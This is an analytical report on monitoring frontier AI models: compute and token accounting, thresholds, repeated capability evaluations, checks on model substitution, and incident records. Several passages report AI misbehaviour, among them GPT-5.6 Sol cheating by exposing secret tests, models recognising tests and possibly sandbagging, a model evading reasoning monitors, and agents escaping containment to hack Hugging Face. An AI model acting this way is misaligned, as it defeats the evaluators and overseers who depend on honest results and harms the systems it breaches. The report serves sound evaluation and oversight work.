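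Ansari rates 20 mechanisms against four adversaries (the developer, the company running the service, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes the model), each at three levels of resources. Thirteen are rated adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against a government running its own service, and 17 are rated inadequate in that case.

Readiness therefore depends on the cooperation of the company running the service. Across all three levels of resources, only 11 of the 60 ratings against a dishonest operator are "adequate". Token accounting is never rated adequate, even against the least capable operator, because the operator writes the counts. Frontier developers usually run their own services, so this weakness matters most for monitoring them.

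### What a token count contains

Counting tokens is still the natural place to start, because every large provider already does it. Each reply to a customer's software includes a usage record. Anthropic's has separate counts for input tokens, output tokens, tokens written to a cache, tokens read from it, and "thinking" tokens, which the model generates while reasoning.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. Suppose the example model handled this request, the answer was 326 tokens long, and 8,000 of the prompt's 10,000 tokens were already in the cache.

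| Part of the request | Tokens | Compute at 2N |
|---|---|---|
| New part of the prompt | 2,000 | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Cached part of the prompt | 8,000 | Almost none |
| Reasoning | 2,624 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| Answer | 326 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Total | 12,950 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |

Multiplying all 12,950 tokens by 2N would overestimate the compute 2.6-fold. The categories can also overlap. For example, OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output tokens, so adding its reasoning count to its output count would count the reasoning tokens twice. A regulator collecting these figures would need to define each category first, because providers record them differently.

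### Why a bill isn't yet evidence

Customers can't check the number of reasoning tokens, which account for about half the compute in that request, because most major providers show at most a summary of the model's reasoning. The customer pays for 2,624 tokens without seeing them. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could inflate the hidden count to charge more, and proposes audits to check whether the count is plausible for the question and answer. Such an audit might catch gross inflation, but it couldn't determine the exact count.

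A provider reporting to a regulator might have the opposite incentive, to understate its compute. The two incentives could offset each other if the same records had to support both the customers' invoices and the regulator's total, because the provider could then lower the total only by giving up revenue or keeping two sets of books.

Bills can also be wrong even when every item on them is genuine. Many customers reach a model through a broker, a company that passes their requests to a provider. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a broker could charge for one call twice and omit another, and the total would still add up. The broker could also bill for one model and use a cheaper one.

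The TokenProv system has the parties sign a record each time a call passes from one to the next. An auditor then matches every call the provider accepted with exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill. The provider must also show that the token count belongs to that call, using either protected hardware or a cryptographic proof. The provider can commit to the data at the time of the call and generate the proof only if someone asks for an audit.

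Du and colleagues have built a convincing prototype for checking a customer's bill. In tests on five models, the version with signed receipts ran at 94–107% of normal speed, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts to cheat it. However, the prototype can check only calls for which someone has kept signed evidence, and when a developer runs a model for itself, there is no customer to keep that evidence.

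Billing data has a serious gap for a regulator because it omits the company's own research, free accounts and the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. A regulator also can't convert tokens into FLOP without the number of active parameters, which developers of closed models rarely publish. To use billing data as evidence, a regulator would need that number, monthly token totals for each model including unbilled use, and the cloud company's chip-hours to compare them with.

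### Is training compute still a useful threshold?

Both sides of this dispute accept that training compute is a crude measure of risk. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that thresholds based on it are shortsighted. As Ansari summarises her case, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and thresholds don't account for capability that comes from how people use a model.

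Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They think a threshold should only select models for closer examination, and the results should determine which safeguards a developer needs. A first filter has to be inexpensive and work early. Regulators can estimate training compute before a run begins, but they can't test a model until it exists or count its users until it launches. Heim and Koessler would add capability tests and user numbers later, to catch the most capable and most widely used models.

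*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats the threshold as a filter and calls for a way to update it. It cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a model's performance with a sixteenth of the compute three years later.

Their reply to Hooker is persuasive about when to begin scrutiny, but it doesn't help with a model that starts below the threshold and gains capability after deployment. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that, with 10,000 times more inference compute, performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

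A threshold could also count inference compute, either as a running total or per task. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference compute in any measure of performance. A running total would mostly measure a model's popularity. The example model's training and inference compute together would pass 10²⁶ FLOP after 205 days of service, even if none of its answers had improved. Compute per task is closer to capability, but it changes from one request to the next. Ord objects that a threshold based on it would regulate how people use a model, which is harder than regulating the model itself. He suggests a lower training threshold for models that have learned to benefit from long reasoning, though he admits this would be less clear-cut.

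### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose classifying companies rather than models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say lawmakers could use spending on compute instead, or combine the two measures.

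Training compute is becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include synthetic data, failed experiments, or learning that continues after release. The European Commission has since answered the first two questions in its guidelines, but other governments may answer them differently.

Some risks also don't come from any single model. A company could run hundreds of small models together, each far below the compute threshold, or fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against making dangerous capabilities the trigger for regulation, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

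A company's annual spending changes more slowly than its models and is easier for legislators to follow. But a high spending threshold misses smaller companies with powerful models. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak, training the example model costs about $25 million. A company could train 40 such models, each above the EU threshold, before spending $1 billion on compute.

The sample text also leaves out inference, because it counts only spending on developing and training models. A trigger based on all the compute a company buys or runs would include inference, but lawmakers would have to decide how to value chips the company owns and how to treat its affiliates.

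Training-compute thresholds and company-level triggers can be used together. California's law already does this, applying most of its duties only to developers that pass both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A training threshold can identify a new model before release, while a company-level trigger is better suited to regular reports on everything the company runs.

### User privacy

A regulator could do the calculations above using monthly token totals for each model, divided into new input, cached input, reasoning and answers, without reading anyone's prompts. These totals would reveal little about individuals.

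Looking for misuse requires much more detail. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, and says it is unresolved whether laws such as the EU's data protection regulation would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. Providers keep some content for their own checks. OpenAI keeps it for 30 days by default and offers a zero-retention option. For certain advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, Google keeps prompts and answers for 60 days.

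Banks report suspicious transactions and those above a set amount, which regulators adjust over time. AI providers could similarly report only customers who use exceptionally large amounts of inference compute, though customers could stay below the limit by splitting their use across several accounts or providers.

### Openly released models

Metering also covers only the provider's servers, so it misses private copies of open-weight models. If the user rents the chips to run a copy, the cloud company will know how many hours they ran, but there may be no outside record if the user owns them. Ansari also points to networks that split a single request between computers in different countries, so each operator handles only part of the work.

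Hardware still limits what a private user can do. A server with eight H100s running at 40% of peak could process about 700 million of the example model's tokens a day, less than a thousandth of the example's trillion. Ord expects open models to become less dangerous if advanced capabilities depend on heavy inference, because each user would have to pay for it. Ansari is more concerned about small, efficient models that bring such capabilities to consumer hardware. Even the eight-chip server could spend a full day's compute on one problem without any provider recording it.

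## How are capabilities re-tested over time?

A deployed model can become more capable while its recorded training compute barely changes, so evaluators have to test capabilities directly and keep testing them. Results can be compared over time only if each new model gets the same tasks under comparable conditions, with enough repeated runs to distinguish a real change from chance. When the method changes, evaluators also have to re-score older models so that changes in measurement are not mistaken for progress.

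### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known series is METR's. It tracks the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, and a model usually finishes them several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

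1. **Time people on the tasks.** METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. **Set up the model.** On a small development set of tasks, staff choose the software that gives the model its tools and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability.
3. **Run the test.** The model attempts each task in a separate, larger set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all.
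4. **Review the runs.** Software and staff look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens. Several people then decide which runs to re-score.
5. **Fit a curve.** METR estimates how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which it reaches 50%.

Using separate tasks for steps 2 and 3 prevents staff from tuning the set-up to the test itself. The curve in step 5 is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which can be written as:

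P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

The curve hides a lot of variation between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A regulator therefore can't infer from the horizon whether a model can do a particular two-hour task.

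The estimates also have wide margins of error. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

METR has changed its method more than once. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks but didn't re-test models from before 2023, so it couldn't directly compare the old and new growth rates over the whole period. Instead, it used a hybrid series that kept the old values for the oldest models (METR, 2026). In March it corrected an error in its curve fitting. It lists such changes by date, so a reader who finds two different figures for one model can tell whether the method changed in between.

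Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In the original series, which covered 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

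The update also includes tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on these. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

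### How far a result can fall behind

If the time horizons of frontier models double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. With a doubling time of four months, they grow 8-fold (2³) between yearly checks and about 1.7-fold (2^(3/4)) between quarterly ones.

Suppose a developer's safeguards are adequate only for models with a horizon below 40 hours, and its best model today has a horizon of 10 hours. At this rate, the developer would have a 40-hour model in eight months. It would find out four months late if it checked yearly, and one month late if it checked quarterly.

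The doubling time is uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier systems, keeps a similar series for cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

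| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 4 months (the example above) | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026, as Faisal reports it) | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |

In November 2025, an organisation planning yearly checks would have expected cyber horizons to grow less than threefold between checks. Three months later, it would have expected nearly sixfold growth using the same calculation.

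More frequent checks have a different problem, which is that 1.7-fold growth is small compared with the uncertainty of a single estimate. The top of METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 4.7 times the bottom. Comparing two models on the same tasks removes some of this error, since a task that METR has mistimed affects both estimates. Even so, growth that is clear across ten points on the chart may not be visible between two neighbouring ones.

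These rates describe progress from one frontier model to the next. A deployed model's capabilities change only when its developer updates it or someone changes its tools or how long it can run, so their growth has to be measured separately.

### Why ten runs can't establish a change

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a later checkpoint, a newer saved version of the same model, succeeded in 6 of 10.

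The success rate doubled, but ten runs of each version are too few to establish that the model improved. Fisher's exact test shows why. There were nine successes in 20 runs. If the two versions were equally capable, those nine successes could have fallen anywhere among the 20 runs, and there are 167,960 ways to place them. In 31,060 of these, the earlier version gets three successes or fewer. In another 31,060, it gets six or more, which is an equally large gap in the other direction. Therefore:

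p = (31,060 + 31,060) / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Two identical models would produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%, which would have required nine successes out of ten from the later version. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at roughly 7–65% for the earlier version and 26–88% for the later one.

If the two versions' true success rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need almost 50 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That may be affordable, since a typical run on a newer and harder AISI range costs $168, or $8,400 for 50 runs. Staff time and the wait for results may be bigger obstacles, because a typical run there takes about 15 hours.

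One success can be enough to show that a model can do something. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the later checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that its predecessor could not complete. The later checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. Even if the predecessor had failed all ten of its own runs, Fisher's test would give p = 0.21, so the success rates alone don't prove an improvement. But if the developer had claimed that the model could not complete this attack, the first success would have disproved the claim.

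Some capability changes are large enough to detect with a dozen runs. In late 2026 AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building it and expected no model released that year to solve it. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.002.

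### Putting many tests on one scale

Zero Energy also shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. Once a model succeeds on every run, the test can't measure further improvement. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years, which is too short for a long series of re-tests.

Its answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, but many have taken several, and these overlaps show how difficult each benchmark is relative to the others. The index then fits a curve to each benchmark:

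expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark with a steep curve will saturate quickly, while one with a shallow curve can distinguish models over a wider range.

Small differences in capability are easier to see on hard benchmarks, as two small models from 2025 show. GPT-5 mini, with an index value of about 142 at one setting, scored 78% on a set of mock competition problems but only 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. GPT-5 nano, with an index value of about 139, scored 8% on FrontierMath. A difference of about three index points corresponded to more than double the FrontierMath score, but it would look much smaller on an easy benchmark.

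Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists the model's score on the index as 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5, released 13 months earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since reached the top of the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

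*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's, so a small rise in a score may reflect a large gain in ability, and a large rise may reflect a small one. A 17-point rise in Epoch AI's index is therefore good evidence that models improved, but it can't establish that they improved as much as during an earlier 17-point rise.

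Measured progress also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes it easy to train models on them with reinforcement learning. Progress in other fields may not have accelerated as much.

Public series also leave out models that only the developer can use. METR had inside access to Anthropic's data from August to October 2026, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had previously published 1.7, and METR attributed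 the difference to the inclusion of unreleased models.

### CAISI's comparisons

The US institute CAISI publishes individual assessments, mostly of Chinese open-weight models, and places them on a chart of capability over time. The chart's unit has a definite meaning. According to NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task:

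odds ratio = 10^(points / 400)

A model that solves half the tasks has 1-to-1 odds of solving a given task. A model 400 points higher has 10-to-1 odds and solves about 91% of them. The chart also shows 95% intervals, so readers can see which differences are too small to trust.

CAISI often reports how far a model lags the frontier in time. In April 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but still behind the leading US models. CAISI had earlier described Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which it had already evaluated.

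A delay in months is easy to understand, but it depends on which tasks CAISI chooses and how fast the leading models improve. For example, a model whose capabilities don't change could still fall another month behind every month.

CAISI and UK AISI also test models together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a Moonshot AI model between its launch on 16 July and the planned release of its weights by 27 July. Testing before the release is valuable because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The two institutes found the model significantly weaker than the latest leading models on preliminary cyber tests.

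### When a model outgrows the test

METR's series shows that a model's 50% horizon is hard to measure when models improve faster than evaluators can write tasks. To locate the horizon reliably, the evaluator needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. If the model completes nearly everything, the 50% point is beyond the data and METR has to extrapolate.

In January 2026, METR's tasks included 31 that take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but these are the hardest to time, since paying several experts to spend weeks on each one would be slow and expensive.

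*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in human task times affects the results. The reanalysis, which relied on AI-written code, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

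These results are compatible because an error that multiplies every horizon by 2.3 raises the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and METR could have introduced one if it gave harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this. Until someone checks, there is more reason to trust METR's growth rate than any single horizon.

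### The GPT-5.6 Sol result

Cheating can affect a result even more than uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

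The estimate depends on how METR scores these runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Too far beyond the tasks to estimate |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. At one doubling every four months, that difference equals about 18 months of progress.

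None of the three ways of treating cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the range extends to more than five years of full-time work.

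METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. Publishing all three was still much better than publishing only 11.3 hours, which would have given readers no idea how fragile that figure was. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a later evaluator would need the exact prompts to repeat the test.

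### Test results and ordinary work

A model with a long time horizon on METR's tasks won't necessarily perform as well in a real job. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR times start without background knowledge, like a new employee or a contractor. An experienced employee would often be faster.

OpenAI tracks its agents' success over time using its own research work, as described in *Research acceleration*. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run models.

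A success rate of nearly half on tasks of two to four hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of about three hours, less than a tenth of the work-week figure in METR's update. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI estimates both the success rates and the human times, and its staff choose which tasks to give to agents. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference is evidence that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

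Naam's criticism is strong against using METR's chart to predict when AI will replace researchers. It is weaker against using the chart to monitor cyber capability, because breaking into a network also has a clear measure of success. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's series, which is a different weakness.

### Models that recognise tests

An evaluator also has to consider whether the model is behaving normally. A model that recognises a test might follow the rules more carefully than usual, which would distort a safety test. It might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and a capability test would then give too low a result.

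There is good evidence that current models recognise tests. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra did.

The evidence that models are currently sandbagging is weaker. The same post notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and raises sandbagging as a possible concern. But thezvi attributes this worry more to general suspicion than to the scores, and such a small drop could easily be chance.

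Evaluators can look for sandbagging in a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning. This check may be becoming less useful, since GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did in some of OpenAI's tests. Odd results are another clue, such as a model failing easy tasks while completing harder ones of the same kind. METR has also published MALT, a set of examples of cheating and sandbagging that other researchers can use to test their detection methods.

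METR would not automatically be reassured if a future model showed far less bad behaviour, because the model might have learned to hide it rather than improved. METR says a test before release can't show which happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

For these reasons, it is safest to treat a capability result as a minimum. AISI described its Zero Energy results this way and said the models' real capabilities were probably higher.

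### Is the model in service the one that was tested?

After an evaluation, a company might replace the tested model with a newer checkpoint or a version that is cheaper to run. METR has to consider this even when it tests open-weight models through an outside host, and it looks for a host that runs them correctly and consistently.

The simplest way to check whether a model has changed is to save a set of prompts and answers during the evaluation and send the same prompts again later. Different answers don't prove that the model has changed, because most services choose each word partly at random, and rounding differences between chips can change an answer even without that randomness. Outsiders therefore have to compare many answers to see whether the overall pattern has changed.

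In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the service, and several from a trusted copy of the model. The test then compares how similar the answers are:

D = S(trusted, trusted) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(trusted, service)

Each S is an average similarity between pairs of answers. If both sets come from the same model, an answer from the service should resemble a trusted answer about as closely as the trusted answers resemble each other, so D should be close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set but only 0.5 between them, D is 0.2. To check whether this difference could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often D is at least 0.2.

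With an average of ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues' method had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a range of changes, such as compressing the model, fine-tuning it or adding a watermark to its text. They then tested 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released. With a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two of 31 honest services would fail by chance, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. They don't prove dishonesty, since a faulty set-up could also cause them.

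In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect when a provider has substituted a different model. Methods that used only the text of the answers struggled to detect small changes, such as mild compression, and substitutions that affected only some requests. Methods that used token probabilities, the chances a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, worked better, but many services don't reveal them.

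When a service reveals token probabilities, a single token of output can be enough to detect a change in the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Timothée Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly requested one token and compared the average probabilities over time. Their method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier methods, so an outsider could afford to check a service every day.

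Frequent re-tests need a stricter standard of evidence. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, weekly tests of a model that never changed would produce two or three false alarms a year on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year near 5%, the tester would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per test.

### What these checks can prove about closed models

Gao and colleagues could compare each service with weights that Meta had published. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, outsiders have no trusted copy, so they have to compare later answers with ones collected during the evaluation. A match would be evidence that the service hadn't changed since then, but the developer could still have given the evaluator a special version from the start. The evaluator could check for this by sending the same prompts through an ordinary customer account without telling the developer.

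Evaluators sometimes ask for a version of a model that differs from the public one. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, and AISI tested OpenAI's models without the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. Testing such a version makes sense when the aim is to find out what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards. But because the versions differ by design, evaluators who compare their answers can't separate the intended differences from the effects of a secret change to the weights.

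A signed model identity could show that a deployed model has the same weights as the one tested. The developer would register a hash of the tested weights, and the hardware running the service would sign a statement that it had loaded weights with the same hash. Ansari rates this kind of attestation as near-term. The signature would also have to cover the system's instructions, tools and limit on inference compute.

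Comparing answers can't measure how dangerous a change is. A compressed model may write slightly differently but be just as capable, and a new tool may make a system much better at hacking without changing its ordinary answers. But an outsider can run comparisons continuously, whereas METR's full test takes at least a week or two. The outsider could use a change in the answers as a reason to repeat the capability test, with enough runs to find out whether anything important has changed.

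## What do incident and vulnerability records add?

Repeating a capability test only checks again for failures that someone has already thought of. Records of incidents and vulnerabilities can reveal failures that no test covered, and give an evaluator a reason to check an old result early. The records are incomplete, because most entries depend on a developer reporting something, a journalist finding out about it or an outsider happening to notice it. They are therefore much better for prompting a re-check than for measuring how often AI systems fail.

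### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

A flaw in a test environment that would let an AI agent reach the internet is a vulnerability, even if no agent ever finds it. If an agent uses the flaw to get out and an engineer stops it before it reaches anyone else's systems, that is a near miss. If the agent breaks into another company's servers, that is an incident. Fixing the flaw beforehand would prevent both.

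Official definitions differ most on near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose AI definitions many governments use, counts only events that led to harm, as does the EU's AI Act. California's law mostly requires harm too, with an exception for models that deceive their developers.

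The EU's Code of Practice gives near misses more weight. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) points out that near misses can prompt updates to Model Reports and oblige a developer to reassess its whole safety framework, and that developers must consider them when looking for new risks. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for AI.

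It is also unclear what counts as one incident. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. A database could record this as one incident, one per organisation whose systems the agents entered, or one per agent. Two accurate databases could therefore have very different totals.

### Who keeps the records

| Record | Who submits | What someone checks | What is missing |
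|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Developers | The regulator can ask follow-up questions | Incidents the developer hasn't noticed or considers too minor; public access |
| OECD monitor | Nobody; software collects news articles | Software classifies the articles | Anything the press doesn't cover |
| AI Incident Database | Members of the public | Editors apply the database's definition | Private or gradual harms, and many outside the English-speaking world |
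| Software vulnerability lists | Researchers and software makers | Whether the flaw is distinct and which products it affects | Harmful model behaviour with no identifiable software fault |
| AI flaw-disclosure schemes | Outside researchers and users | The developer investigates the flaw | Public access, and often whether other companies' models share the flaw |

Mandatory reports should contain the best information, because developers have the logs, but the public rarely sees these reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that EU reports on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models go to different authorities, none of which has a duty to combine or publish them. California and New York don't require publication either. Unpublished reports can still be useful. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue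 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that existing regulators could act on some of the harms such reports reveal without new AI-specific powers.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template concentrates on identifying the product and its software version, while the OECD's proposed form collects more about how people were using the system and how autonomously it was working. An evaluator needs both kinds of information to reproduce a failure.

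The OECD monitor covers a lot of news, but its automatic labels can be wrong. *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) is its entry on the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The entry's summary and label are both AI-generated. According to the summary, the agents breached other companies' systems, but the label is "hazard", meaning a potential danger, because "no realized harm or incident is described". The label seems to be based on an article about the political reaction instead of the events themselves. Anyone counting incidents by label would miss this entry.

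A database with more entries doesn't necessarily contain more cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched both public databases for incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users. For 2025, the OECD monitor had 77 matching entries and the AI Incident Database had 12. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, the OECD monitor had three individual cases and the AI Incident Database had six.

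Software vulnerability lists have the most settled format. The best known, the CVE list, gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, so anyone using the affected software can check whether they have fixed it. This works well for flaws in the software around a model, but less well when a model gives dangerous instructions in response to a cleverly worded request. In that case there is no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining may make the behaviour rarer without eliminating it.

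Developers' own disclosure schemes cover some of these problems. Anthropic pays selected researchers to find weaknesses in its models and has an email address for safety problems. Google has a rewards programme for AI vulnerabilities, and Microsoft accepts anonymous reports. But a researcher who finds a weakness in several companies' models may have to report it to each company separately. Researchers may also fear legal action. Cohere promises protection for legitimate research, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for outside evaluators.

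### What developers say they monitor

Sidhu and colleagues also checked the published safety and security frameworks of 11 developers for what each promised to do after release. Eight clearly described bug bounties (payments for finding flaws). Seven described monitoring users, six described a channel for reporting problems, and four described a way for employees to raise concerns. About half had a dedicated framework for responding to incidents. Only Microsoft and Nvidia clearly described a way to track a model's outputs after release. Meta's framework mentioned some of these practices only in general terms and omitted others.

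These figures are based on published documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For example, the survey's table marks xAI's bug bounties as ambiguous, although the text lists them as part of xAI's disclosure programme.

The survey also rated OpenAI's incident response as unclear, because OpenAI mentioned a plan but gave no operational details. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI committed in a technical report (2026) to centralise and strengthen its incident response.

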